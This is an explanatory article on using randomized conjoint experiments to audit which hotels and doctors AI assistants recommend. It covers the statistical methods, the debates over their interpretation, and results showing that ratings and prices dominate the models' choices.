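# Auditing AI assistants' recommendations with randomized conjoint experiments: what drives the choice, and whether the stated reasons match

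## What is being audited, and why with an experiment?

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini which hotel to book, which doctor to see and which headphones to buy, questions they used to put to search engines, travel agents and friends. An assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to write replies. It often recommends a single option with a short justification, but outsiders can't see what determined the choice. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to measure this with conjoint experiments, a method from market research and political science. They write thousands of descriptions of made-up hotels, doctors or products, set the price, rating and other features at random, have a model choose, and work out from its choices how much each feature mattered.

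Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, made more than sixty thousand calls to twelve language models in this way. In a typical exchange, a parent writes that a family of four is travelling with two young children and has to watch its budget, lists five available hotels and asks which one to book. Two of the five might look like this. (Hotel Marlowe is a sample from the study, and Hotel Calloway combines other values that the researchers used.)

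| | Hotel Marlowe | Hotel Calloway |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 4.7 out of 5 | 4.3 out of 5 |
| Number of reviews | 2,100 | 420 |
| Most recent review | 3 days ago | 11 months ago |
| Price per night | $189 | $129 |
| Affiliation | major international chain | independent |
| Management responds to reviews | yes | no mention |
| Eco-certification (Green Key) | yes | no mention |

Suppose the model picks Hotel Marlowe and explains that the hotel has an excellent rating, plenty of recent reviews and a reasonable price. Each hotel description shown to the model is a *listing*, and the five listings form the *choice set*. A feature such as the guest rating is a *signal*, or attribute, and 4.7 is one of its *levels*. The model's explanation in its own words is the *stated reason*.

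The explanation sounds sensible, but we can't check it from this one exchange. Hotel Marlowe costs $60 more than Hotel Calloway and differs from it in six other ways. The choice may have depended on the rating, or on the eco-label, which the explanation doesn't mention. The assistant may also have picked Hotel Marlowe because it was listed first.

### How many people ask

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,505 US adults conducted for Elon University in May 2026. In the previous week, 65% had used a language model, and 76% of users did product research with one. Two thirds said they check a model's answers against other sources, and 73% said they follow its recommendations at least sometimes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports lower overall use, about half of US adults in February, based on a differently worded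 question.

The figure for travel comes from the industry itself. Mindtrip's *New research reveals travelers are two years ahead of the travel industry*, an August 2026 press release from a group of travel and travel-technology firms, reports that 54% of travellers have used AI to plan a trip. Surveys of shoppers' plans are close to useless here because they contradict each other. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports that 72% of Americans told Bank of America in the autumn of 2026 that they did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a figure from the company Impact that 69% of consumers did plan to.

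Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among shoppers who had not visited the store for at least a week, visits to the product named in an answer rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day of the answer. Most answers therefore led to no visit within a day. But on days when shoppers did open a product page at the store, 44% of those days included a product from their own answer, compared with 1.5% for a matched answer that someone else had received. This makes it unlikely that the products were simply popular, but it doesn't show how many shoppers already had the product in mind when they asked. Both researchers work for a vendor, Scrunch AI, so an independent replication would be useful.

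### Three stages before an answer

Baig and colleagues divide an assistant's work into three stages. In the first, retrieval, the assistant gets candidates by searching an index or calling a tool such as a booking service. In the second, the system assembles these into the candidate set that the model will read. In the third, selection, the model picks from that set. A user of a live product normally sees only the result of all three.

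Most conjoint audits test selection: the researchers write a set of candidates and give it to the model, which chooses without searching. Baig and colleagues used this design because retrieval is opaque, differs between providers and changes over time. If a hotel disappeared from a live assistant's answers, an outsider could not tell whether the model now preferred other hotels or had not received that hotel's listing. A fixed candidate set rules out the second explanation.

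An audit restricted to selection cannot detect when retrieval misses a hotel, which then has no chance of being recommended, however good its rating. Its results apply most directly when the options are already given, as when a user pastes in a shortlist or a shopping agent (an assistant that acts on a web page itself) chooses from a page of products.

### Why collected recommendations do not show causes

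A simpler audit asks live assistants ordinary questions and records their answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) did this with ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. ChatGPT expressed a product preference in the first person in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews, and repeating the same request could produce a different product. Such an audit provides good evidence of what users get but poor evidence of why one product was recommended over another, because the signals occur together in real listings. For example, hotels with high ratings tend to have more reviews and charge more.

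Suppose a city has 100 hotels, 50 rated 4.7 and 50 rated 3.9. Of the hotels rated 4.7, 40 are expensive, compared with 10 of those rated 3.9. If a model responds only to the rating and picks at random among the hotels rated 4.7, 80% of its recommendations will be for expensive hotels, although only half of the city's hotels are expensive. Anyone who scraped those recommendations from the web would conclude that high prices make the model more likely to recommend a hotel, even though price had no influence.

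In this example, the analyst could correct the error by comparing only hotels with the same rating. Among well-rated hotels, 80% are expensive and 80% of the picks are expensive, so the apparent preference for high prices disappears. But this works only for signals the analyst has recorded. According to Baig and colleagues, scraped data leave out demand, quality and the hotel's own listing strategy. A famous hotel may also appear many times in the model's training text. And scraped data usually include the hotel that was picked but not the candidates that lost, so the analyst can't calculate how often a given kind of hotel is picked when it is a candidate.

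Random assignment removes all of these problems at once. If a lottery sets the prices in the imaginary city, about 25 hotels in each rating group will be expensive, and the same model will pick expensive hotels about half the time, which matches their share of the city. If it still picked expensive hotels more often than cheap ones, by more than chance allows, price itself would have to be the cause. The hotels need to be fictitious, since nobody can assign a real hotel a new rating. Baig and colleagues described every hotel as a four-star property near the city centre and drew the names from a pool of 40 neutral ones, such as Hotel Arden and Hotel Bellmore, without regard to the other features. The names therefore carried no real reputation that could affect the choice.

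### Where the method comes from

Social scientists were randomizing what decision-makers see long before AI assistants existed. In a correspondence audit, they send out applications that match except for one feature. In the best-known example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, randomly gave them typically white or typically Black names, and counted how many employers called back. Algorithm audits, whose designs Christian Sandvig and colleagues set out in 2014, apply the same approach to software. The auditor controls the inputs, records the outputs and infers the rule that connects them. Conjoint analysis varies many features at once. Market researchers adopted it in the 1970s to learn what buyers will give up in one feature of a product to get more of another. It spread in political science after a 2014 paper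 by Jens Hainmueller and colleagues, as Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*. Researchers there have used it to study attitudes to subjects such as immigration, housing and women in politics. The seven signals in the table above, at two or three levels each, allow 432 different hotels, too many to compare one by one. Analysts therefore usually report the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each signal, which is the average change in the probability of being chosen when that signal moves from one level to another.

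### Auditing a model and simulating people

Researchers also run conjoint experiments on language models for a different purpose, to save the expense of surveying people. They tell the model to answer as a person of a certain age, sex and education would, and hope that its choices match those of real people. These studies treat the human answers as the standard and count any departure from them as an error.

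Hung and colleagues tested how well this works by re-running six published political science studies with five models. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of one of the original human respondents and showed it the same options. The models often came close to the overall popularity of individual attribute levels and sometimes got the direction of an effect right. They did badly on the size of effects, differences between groups and individual choices, and results varied by model. Even where the models matched the human results, they may have done so because the six studies are widely cited and could have been in their training data. Hung and colleagues conclude that models are not reliable substitutes for human samples. Stronger models may do better, since the study deliberately used affordable ones, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are old by late-2026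 standards.

An audit studies the model's own decisions. If the model favours eco-certified hotels far more than travellers do, hotels and travellers would want to know, even though the same result would be a failure in a study that used the model to simulate travellers. Baig and colleagues therefore don't claim that their estimates describe human travellers. They compare the model's weights with research on how people respond to reviews and prices only to describe how the two differ. Their prompts also ask the model to advise a persona, such as a family on a budget, rather than to play one.

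The two kinds of work are easy to confuse because their statistics can be nearly identical. In the 2026 study that Baig and colleagues discuss as the closest to their own, Reusens and colleagues gave models dilemmas about travel and inferred how much extra the models would pay for features of a room, such as a view. They then compared these amounts with human benchmarks to test whether a model values rooms as a consumer would.

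Evidence that models imitate people badly is therefore no objection to an audit. A more serious worry is that the model in the experiment, which reads five tidy listings through a programming interface, may not behave like the assistant that the public uses. Randomization guarantees that the measured effects are real for the model and task in the experiment, but applying them to any other model or task requires further tests.

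### Stated reasons and revealed weights

This kind of audit yields a second body of evidence with little extra work, because the model also explains each choice. Baig and colleagues instructed their models to return the exact name of one hotel, followed by a reason of one or two sentences. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and what it has already written influences what comes next, so a reason that came first could influence the choice. Putting the name first fixes the recommendation before the model starts to justify it. In a smaller set of 189 trials per model, the researchers reversed the order to see whether the choices would change.

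They could then compare the stated reasons with the *revealed weights*, the influence of each signal as estimated from the model's choices. The term echoes revealed preference in economics, which infers what people value from what they buy rather than what they say. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. If a model always recommended the first hotel in the list, whatever its merits, and praised its rating every time, its explanations might be true of the hotel and still be unfaithful.

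The stated reason is usually the only explanation a traveller gets for the choice. Hotels that were not chosen don't get even that because, as Baig and colleagues point out, they cannot observe the recommendations they failed to win or how their competitors fared. Businesses already pay for generative engine optimization, the practice of shaping content so that AI systems will feature it, even though there is almost no causal evidence about what works. If stated reasons were faithful, a hotel could learn what counts by reading a few dozen of them. Testing whether they are faithful is difficult because a stated reason applies to a single answer, while an attribute's weight is an average over thousands of choices, so a model that chooses by price in most sets may still have picked Hotel Marlowe for its rating.

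## How do randomized listings turn an assistant's picks into weights?

Researchers measure a signal's weight by comparing how often a model picks hotels at one level of the signal with how often it picks hotels at another. The other steps in the method keep that comparison fair and estimate its precision.

### Building the choice sets

Researchers first choose which signals to vary and which levels each one can take. In their hotel audit, Baig and colleagues varied seven signals. The guest rating could be 3.9, 4.3 or 4.7, the number of reviews 45, 420 or 2,100, and the price $129, $189 or $249. The other four signals had two levels each. These choices limit what an audit can find. No hotel in this one was rated below 3.9, so it can't measure how a model treats a hotel rated 3.0. A model also has to understand a signal to respond to it sensibly, so Baig and colleagues asked each model twenty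 times what Green Key certification is.

A program then writes the listings. For each of the five hotels in a set, it draws a level of every signal independently, with all levels equally likely, so a hotel rated 4.7 is as likely to cost $249 as $129. Baig and colleagues required only that no two hotels in a set match on all seven signals. The program also draws the hotel names at random and shuffles the order of the listings. In the finished audit, every level appeared within about one percentage point of its intended frequency.

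Random draws prevent bias even from irrelevant differences between listings that the researchers fail to remove. A test showed that the models slightly preferred some of the 40 supposedly neutral hotel names to others. Since any name was equally likely to appear with any rating or price, these preferences only add a little noise to the estimates.

Each set then goes into a prompt. Baig and colleagues combined three kinds of traveller with nine wordings of the request and ran 112 sets for each of the 27 combinations, or 3,024 per model. All the models saw the same sets, so differences between them can't be due to which hotels were drawn. When a program couldn't read a reply, it resent the request up to twice with a stricter reminder about the format. Only 15 of 61,459 calls remained unusable.

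### From picks to choice rates

Each choice set becomes five rows of data, one per hotel. The table shows a made-up set and leaves out four of the signals. A 1 means yes and a 0 means no.

| Listing | Rated 4.3 | Rated 4.7 | $189 | $249 | Eco-certified | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel Marlowe (4.7, $189, certified) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hotel Calloway (4.3, $129) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
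| Hotel Arden (3.9, $129) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hotel Bellmore (4.7, $249) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A fifth hotel (4.3, $189, certified) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A rating of 3.9 and a price of $129 are the baselines, so they have no columns. The analysis measures the other levels against them.

The 3,024 sets give 15,120 rows per model. The simplest estimate is the share of hotels rated 4.7 that the model picked, minus the share of hotels rated 3.9 that it picked. Across the twelve models, this difference was 31.7 percentage points. For 4.3 against 3.9, it was 10.1 points.

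The differences don't show how often the models picked any of these hotels, but that is easy to recover. One hotel in five wins each set, so the average hotel has a choice rate of 20%. The three ratings were equally common, so their choice rates must average 20% too. If *r* is the rate for hotels rated 3.9, then

$$\frac{r + (r + 10.1) + (r + 31.7)}{3} = 20,$$

which gives an *r* of about 6. The models therefore picked about 6% of the hotels rated 3.9, 16% of those rated 4.3 and 38% of those rated 4.7. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 makes a hotel about six times as likely to win. Even so, a hotel rated 4.7 loses more often than it wins, because it has four rivals, and in about four sets out of five at least one of them also has a 4.7.

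In practice, researchers estimate all the effects together with a linear regression. They regress the "chosen" column on the columns for the levels and for the hotel's position in the list, and each coefficient is the change in the choice rate relative to the baseline. Because the draws are independent, the coefficients are almost the same as the simple subtractions. The regression gets the average effects right even if the model doesn't simply add up the signals.

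### What the AMCE averages over

These coefficients are estimates of the average marginal component effect. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, gave it a formal definition in 2014. Take the rating as the signal of interest. Let *Y*(*t*, *a*, *b*) be 1 if the model picks a hotel with rating *t*, other signals *a* and rivals *b*, and 0 if it doesn't. In slightly simplified notation, the effect of moving from rating *t*₀ to rating *t*₁ is

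$$\text{AMCE}(t_1, t_0) = \sum_{a,\,b} \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(t_1, a, b) - Y(t_0, a, b)\,\big]\; p(a, b).$$

In words, we start with one particular hotel and four particular rivals. We calculate the difference between the probability that the model picks the hotel when its rating is 4.7 and the probability when its rating is 3.9, with everything else unchanged. We then average these differences over every combination of hotel and rivals, weighting each combination by *p*(*a*, *b*), the probability that it occurs in the experiment.

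Nobody could carry this out in full, since 432 possible hotels in five positions make about 15 trillion different sets. But the experiment randomizes the listings, so hotels rated 4.7 and hotels rated 3.9 have, on average, the same prices, number of reviews and rivals. The difference between their choice rates therefore estimates the whole sum.

The 𝔼 in the formula is a further average over whoever is choosing. In a survey, that means the respondents. In the hotel audit, it means the three travellers, the nine wordings and any randomness in the model's replies, and the pooled figures also average over the twelve models. The randomness in the replies was small. Baig and colleagues showed 108 sets to eleven of the models five times each, and eight of the models made the same pick from a given set every time. For a model like that, a hotel either always wins or never wins in any one set, so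 a choice rate of 38% is the share of sets in which it wins, not its chance with a given traveller.

Hainmueller and colleagues need three assumptions to estimate the AMCE. First, earlier choices must not influence later ones. This is a concern with people, who remember what they have just seen, but hardly with a model that gets each set in a fresh exchange. Second, the levels must be assigned at random, as they are in an audit. Third, the order of the options must make no difference. Language models often violate this assumption, but randomizing the order limits the problem. The rating effect is then an average over all the positions in which a hotel might appear, and the position columns in the regression measure the effect of the order itself.

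The definition makes no assumption about how the chooser decides. A model might weigh every signal, or it might pick the cheapest hotel and use the rating only to break ties. The AMCE is defined in both cases, but you can't tell from it which method the model used.

### Conditional logit and the problem of scale

Market researchers and economists usually analyse such data with a conditional logit, which Daniel McFadden introduced in 1974 and which does assume something about the decision. Each hotel *i* has a utility *V*ᵢ, a score that adds up the contributions of its signals. Each contribution is a coefficient *β* times the value of the signal. The probability that the model picks hotel *i* from a set of five is

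$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{e^{V_1} + e^{V_2} + e^{V_3} + e^{V_4} + e^{V_5}}.$$

If the five utilities are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the formula gives the best hotel a 37% chance of being picked, the next one 22%, and the other three 14% each. Doubling all the utilities raises the best hotel's chance to 56% and lowers the others to 21% and 8% each. The order of the hotels and the trade-offs between signals stay the same, but the choices become more consistent.

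Coefficients from different models aren't directly comparable. The formula assumes that each hotel's utility gets a random shock and that the chooser takes the hotel with the highest total. The data only show how large the utilities are relative to the typical shock, a ratio known as the scale. If a rating of 4.7 has a coefficient of 2 for one model and 1 for another, the coefficients alone don't show whether the second model gives ratings half as much weight, or gives every attribute the same weight as the first but has random shocks twice as large.

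Baig and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, from 0.7 to 0. This changed the scale of the logit coefficients but barely changed their ratios. The effect of a top rating was 1.07 times the size of the price effect at the higher temperature and 1.06 times at the lower one. At temperature 0 the coefficients may not have finite values, because if a model always follows the same rule, the logit's fit keeps improving as the coefficients grow. For that case, Baig and colleagues planned to use a version of the logit that penalizes extreme coefficients, or to report only choice shares and AMCEs.

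Baig and colleagues made the AMCE their main measure because a change in probability means the same thing for every model. An increase of ten percentage points is ten more recommendations per hundred sets. They call the AMCE "scale-free" for this reason, which is right about the units but a little too strong otherwise, because the AMCE also depends on how consistently a model chooses. A model that chooses erratically has smaller AMCEs than a consistent one with the same priorities, and a model that picked at random would have an AMCE of zero for every signal. So when one model has a smaller rating effect than another, a hotel really will gain fewer recommendations from a better rating, but the two models may still have the same priorities. To check whether they do, a researcher should compare the ratios between each model's effects.

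### How precise are the estimates?

An estimate from random listings varies by chance, and the standard error measures how much. The usual formula assumes that every row of data is independent. Rows from the same choice set are not, because a model that picks one hotel can't pick the other four. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that in a survey with two options per task, the answer for one option determines the answer for the other. They recommend clustering standard errors by respondent, which allows for any pattern of dependence among one person's answers.

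An audited model has no respondents to cluster by, so Baig and colleagues clustered standard errors by choice set. This also matters when the twelve models' results are pooled, because models that read the same five hotels often pick the same one, and counting their answers as independent would overstate the precision. For management response, pooling roughly halved the standard error that Baig and colleagues had expected from 3,024 sets. Four times as much independent data would have done the same, so the twelve models gave about as much precision on this estimate as four independent ones.

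Repeating a question can be even less useful. If a model gives the same answer to the same set five times, the last four answers add no information about its weights. Treating them as new data would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five. Baig and colleagues used their repeated sets only to measure consistency and left them out of the main estimates. Money for more calls is better spent on new choice sets.

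How many sets are enough depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to see. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study would find statistically significant 80% of the time. Baig and colleagues simulated their experiment before running it and got about 1.8 points for signals with two levels, 2.3 for the rating and 5.4 for an interaction, the question of whether a high rating counts for more when many reviews back it up. The figure for two-level signals is easy to check by hand. Half of the 15,120 rows have the signal and half don't, and the average choice rate is 20%, so the standard error of the difference is

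$$\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7560} + \tfrac{1}{7560}\right)} \approx 0.0065,$$

or 0.65 points. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size to show up 80% of the time, which makes 1.8 points. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample. Some of the audit's side experiments used 189 sets per model, a sixteenth of the main sample, so for a single model they would miss most effects smaller than about 7 points.

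### Showing that a signal has no effect

Management response had an estimated effect of 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.7. An insignificant result like this doesn't by itself show that there was no effect, since a small study can miss even a large one. Researchers can use an equivalence test to rule out effects large enough to matter. They first choose the smallest effect they would care about, here 1.5 points in either direction, then test whether they can rule out an effect above +1.5 and whether they can rule out one below −1.5. Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between the two limits. For management response that interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the signal passes easily.

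It passes the test because the data are pooled across models. With one model's data the interval would be about twice as wide, so even a signal with no effect would fail about half the time. An audit of this size can therefore show with some confidence that the panel ignores a signal on average, but often can't show that a particular model does.

The limits are a matter of judgement. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose between hiring systems that differed in error rates and safeguards. They tested whether a right of appeal becomes more attractive when a system wrongly rejects more people, and decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points would be negligible. The change stayed within that limit and also within a stricter limit of 3 points. Reporting the stricter result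 is good practice because readers who think 5 points is too generous can see that the conclusion still holds.

Large samples create the opposite problem by making tiny effects statistically significant. In the hotel audit, belonging to a chain lowered a hotel's choice rate by 1.8 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.4. The effect is clearly different from zero, but the interval includes values below 1.5 points, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth caring about.

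### Fixing the design in advance

Audits are easy to rerun, so researchers can try different prompts, signals and analyses until something interesting turns up. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm when no signal matters. Baig and colleagues wrote down twelve hypotheses beforehand and used the Holm correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among the twelve at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 12, the next with 0.05 divided by 11, and so on. They labelled everything else exploratory, including the results for individual models, the position effect, and the comparison of stated reasons with revealed weights.

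They also generated all the choice sets before the first real call and computed a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. A matching fingerprint shows that the files have not changed. To convince outsiders that the files came before the data, the researchers also need someone else to have seen the fingerprint or the plan in time. A public registry can provide a dated record of either, and Wang and colleagues posted their plan on one before they looked at their data.

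Researchers who check results as they come in and stop once they are significant can greatly raise the rate of false alarms, because ordinary p-values and confidence intervals are valid for a single look at a sample size chosen beforehand. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) adapts a method that permits constant checking by replacing the p-value with a running measure of evidence. If there is no effect, the chance that this measure ever reaches 20 is at most about 5%, however often the researchers look, so they can stop as soon as it does. In many of the settings tested, more than half of the studies could stop early, and the average saving was often above a quarter of the sample. The experiments involve human respondents, but the method would suit audits well because the data arrive one call at a time and each call costs money.

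Even with these safeguards, the interval for the top rating, from 30.9 to 32.4 points, describes only how precisely the audit measured the average across its twelve models. Those models were not a random sample of all the assistants in use, and the result for a thirteenth could fall well outside the interval.

### The dispute over the AMCE

Political scientists have argued about what an AMCE means ever since it became popular. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that it can point in the opposite direction from what most choosers prefer. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) gives an example with five voters and candidates who differ in sex and party, which works just as well with hotels. Suppose five assistants choose between pairs of hotels that differ only in price and affiliation. Three look at price first and,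 when prices are equal, prefer a chain. The other two look at affiliation first and always prefer an independent hotel.

| | Ranking, from best to worst | Contests that chain hotels win | Contests that independents win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistants | cheap chain, cheap independent, expensive chain, expensive independent | 4 of 6 each | 2 of 6 each |
| Two assistants | cheap independent, expensive independent, cheap chain, expensive chain | 1 of 6 each | 5 of 6 each |

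Three of the five assistants prefer the chain when prices are equal. But over all contests, chain hotels win 14 times out of 30 and independents win 16, so the AMCE of belonging to a chain is −2/30, or about −7 percentage points. It is negative because the two assistants that prefer independents do so strongly enough to outweigh the other three's mild preference for chains.

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto reply, in Imai's summary, that the AMCE was always meant as an average difference in vote share. Imai considers both sides' claims true, and the disagreement is about which quantity is worth knowing. For an audit, the defenders have the better case, because a hotel owner wants to know how many recommendations the hotel will gain or lose, whether they come from a few assistants with strong preferences or many with weak ones. The warning from Abramson and colleagues still applies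 to how people describe the results. The pooled penalty of 1.8 points for chains doesn't imply that most of the twelve models prefer independent hotels. The pooled figure also isn't quite a market share, since it gives a small model that runs on a laptop as much weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

An AMCE also depends on which other hotels appear, because of the weights *p*(*a*, *b*) in its definition. For example, an assistant might always pick the cheaper of two hotels and compare ratings only when the prices are equal. If half of all hotels are cheap and half are expensive, prices are equal half the time, and a high rating instead of a low one raises the choice rate by 25 points. If nine in ten are cheap, prices are equal much more often, and the same difference in rating raises the choice rate by 41 points under the same rule.

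Hainmueller and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could choose weights that exaggerate an effect. They suggest making all combinations equally likely unless there is a good reason not to, and disclosing the weights. They also mention weighting combinations by how often they occur in the real world. The hotel audit made all combinations equally likely, so its sets contain many more cheap hotels with excellent ratings than a real city would. In one check, Baig and colleagues left out the sets in which some hotel was plainly better or worse than another, and the rating and price effects changed by about 2.4 points. This is reassuring, but it doesn't test the weights on a realistic mix of hotels.

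Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If management responses made a model more likely to pick badly rated hotels and equally less likely to pick well-rated ones, the AMCE would be zero even though the signal influenced many choices. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that a narrow confidence interval around zero can hide such effects, and offers a test of whether a factor matters in any way, given the others. The equivalence test for management response rules out a sizeable average effect, but not effects that cancel out.

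### Comparing groups with marginal means

The AMCE measures each level against a baseline, so the choice of baseline can change how groups appear to differ. Suppose an assistant picks 30% of the hotels at $129, 20% of those at $189 and 10% of those at $249 when advising families, and 20% at every price when advising business travellers. It picks $189 hotels equally often for both groups. Measured against $129, however, the effect of a $189 price is −10 points for families and zero for business travellers, so families seem less favourable to $189 hotels. Measured against $249, the effect is +10 points for families and still zero for business travellers, so families seem more favourable.

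Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this problem in published work and recommended reporting *marginal means* instead. The marginal mean of a level is how often options with that level are chosen, averaged over everything else. The 6%, 16% and 38% for the three hotel ratings are marginal means. Marginal means need no baseline and can be compared directly between two groups.

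Choice rates are relative because the chooser has to pick something. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, which implies choice rates of roughly 56% and 44%. When the same people rated each proposal separately, even the less popular features scored above the middle of the scale. Likewise, a low choice rate in a hotel audit means that the model preferred other hotels in the set, but it might have been willing to recommend the losing hotel if it had considered that hotel separately.

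### Importance shares and the range of levels

A signal with three levels has two AMCEs, which makes it awkward to rank signals or compare their weights with a model's stated reasons. Researchers often summarize each signal with a single importance share, which is the range of its effects, from worst level to best, divided by the sum of all the signals' ranges. In the hotel audit, the range was 31.7 points for rating and 30.0 for price, and all the ranges, including list position, summed to 88.7. Rating's share was therefore 36% and price's was 34%.

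These shares depend heavily on the levels the researchers chose. Suppose they had left out the $249 hotels and everything else had stayed the same. The range for price would be the 21.4 points between $129 and $189, the total would fall to 80.1, and price's share would be about 27%. The rating's share would rise to 40%, even though the models treated ratings the same as before. In a real experiment, the other effects would probably shift a little too, since each hotel would be compared with a different set of alternatives. Adding hotels rated 2.5 would very likely raise the rating's share further.

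The audit found that raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 influenced the models' picks about as much as lowering the price from $249 to $129. It can't establish that ratings influence these picks more than prices do. An importance share is meaningful only alongside the levels tested, because two audits that use different levels can report different shares for the same model.

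## Which signals move recommendations of hotels and doctors?

Ratings and prices affect the models' picks far more than anything else in a listing, for both hotels and doctors. The evidence comes from two audits with the same basic design. Baig and colleagues published the hotel audit in June 2026, and two of its three authors published the doctor audit, *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026), in August. In the doctor audit, seven models each read 3,024 sets of five fictitious family doctors, again with three kinds of user and nine wordings of the request. The table gives the pooled effects in percentage points, against an average choice rate of 20%.

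| Change in the listing | Hotels | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 | +8.1 |
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.7 | +31.4 |
| Middle price instead of lowest ($189 or $129; $140 or $90) | −21.4 | −14.5 |
| Highest price instead of lowest ($249 or $129; $190 or $90) | −30.0 | −20.0 |
| Middle number of reviews instead of lowest (420 or 45; 85 or 12) | +2.3 | +4.8 |
| Highest number of reviews instead of lowest (2,100 or 45; 400 or 12) | +8.3 | +8.4 |
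| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Responds to reviews or feedback | +0.1 (not significant) | +2.1 |
| Eco-certified | +11.6 | |
| Chain instead of independent hotel | −1.8 | |
| University hospital system instead of independent practice | | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Telehealth available | | +2.8 |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | | +2.1 |
| Female instead of male name | | +2.5 |

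### Hotels

Price and rating have nearly the same effect on which hotels the models pick. They picked about 37% of the hotels at $129, 16% at $189 and 7% at $249, compared with 38% of those rated 4.7, 16% at 4.3 and 6% at 3.9. In both cases most of the gain comes from reaching the best level. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.3 adds 10 percentage points, and raising it from 4.3 to 4.7 adds another 22. In most sets some rival has the top rating or the lowest price, so a middling level is rarely enough, and the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the models favor the best level for its own sake.

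All twelve models favoured higher ratings and lower prices. The effect of eco-certification varied widely, from 0.2 percentage points in one model to 29.9 in another, which picked about 35% of the certified hotels and 5% of the others. The pooled effect of 11.6 points is therefore a poor predictor of how a Green Key certificate would affect a hotel's chances with any particular assistant.

The researchers expected hotel chains to benefit, because standardized service lowers a traveller's risk, but chains received a small penalty. The paper still counts this hypothesis among the ten of twelve that it calls supported, and states that no effect had the opposite sign from the one predicted. The statistical test checks only whether an effect differs from zero, in either direction. If the effect must also go in the predicted direction, nine of the twelve predictions held.

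The audit detected no effect of management response, but it only compared listings that said the hotel responded to reviews with listings that didn't mention it. It can't show how a model would treat a hotel whose listing states that management ignores its reviews.

Baig and colleagues also predicted that a high rating would count for more when it is based on many reviews, as it should if a model treats the number of reviews as a sign of how reliable the rating is. The rating effect did grow with the number of reviews, and the interaction was highly significant. But a model that simply adds the two signals can produce the same pattern. Suppose a hotel competes in a conditional logit against four rivals, each with a utility of 0, and a top rating raises its utility from −1 to 1. Its chance of winning rises from 8% to 40%, a gain of 32 points. If many reviews add 0.5 to its utility whatever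 the rating, the same improvement raises its chance from 13% to 53%, a gain of 40 points. The rating effect is larger only because the extra reviews had already made the hotel more competitive.

Gillani and Baig saw this problem and planned to accept the interaction in the doctor audit only if it had the same sign and was statistically significant in a conditional logit. They report that the sign matched, but not whether the interaction was significant. So neither audit gives strong evidence that the models use the number of reviews to judge how far to trust a rating.

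A second predicted interaction, that a large number of reviews would count for less when the latest one is old, did not appear.

### How the traveller changes the weights

The three travellers in the hotel audit were a business traveller who wanted convenience and reliability, a family on a budget, and a couple who said sustainability mattered to them. Baig and colleagues report most of the differences in dollars per night. These amounts depend partly on how strongly price affects the picks for each traveller, but readers can easily use them to calculate the ratios between effects.

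| | Business traveller | Budget family | Eco-minded couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a top rating, relative to the $120 price difference | 1.27 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Effect of eco-certification, relative to a top rating | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Price outweighed the rating only for the family, and the eco-label had its largest effect for the couple, as one would hope if the assistant takes the request into account. The penalty for chain hotels was largest for the couple and disappeared for the business traveller. More surprisingly, the eco-label had about a quarter of the effect of a top rating for the business traveller, who had not mentioned the environment.

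### Comparison with human travellers

Baig and colleagues conclude that the models broadly reproduce human priorities, with ratings and prices first and ratings well ahead of the number of reviews, but give too much weight to eco-certification and too little to management response and chain membership. They compare only the order of the signals because the human studies they cite report correlations and elasticities (the percentage change in an outcome, such as a hotel's revenue, when a signal rises by 1%), while an audit reports changes in the probability of being chosen. These measures can't be converted directly into one another.

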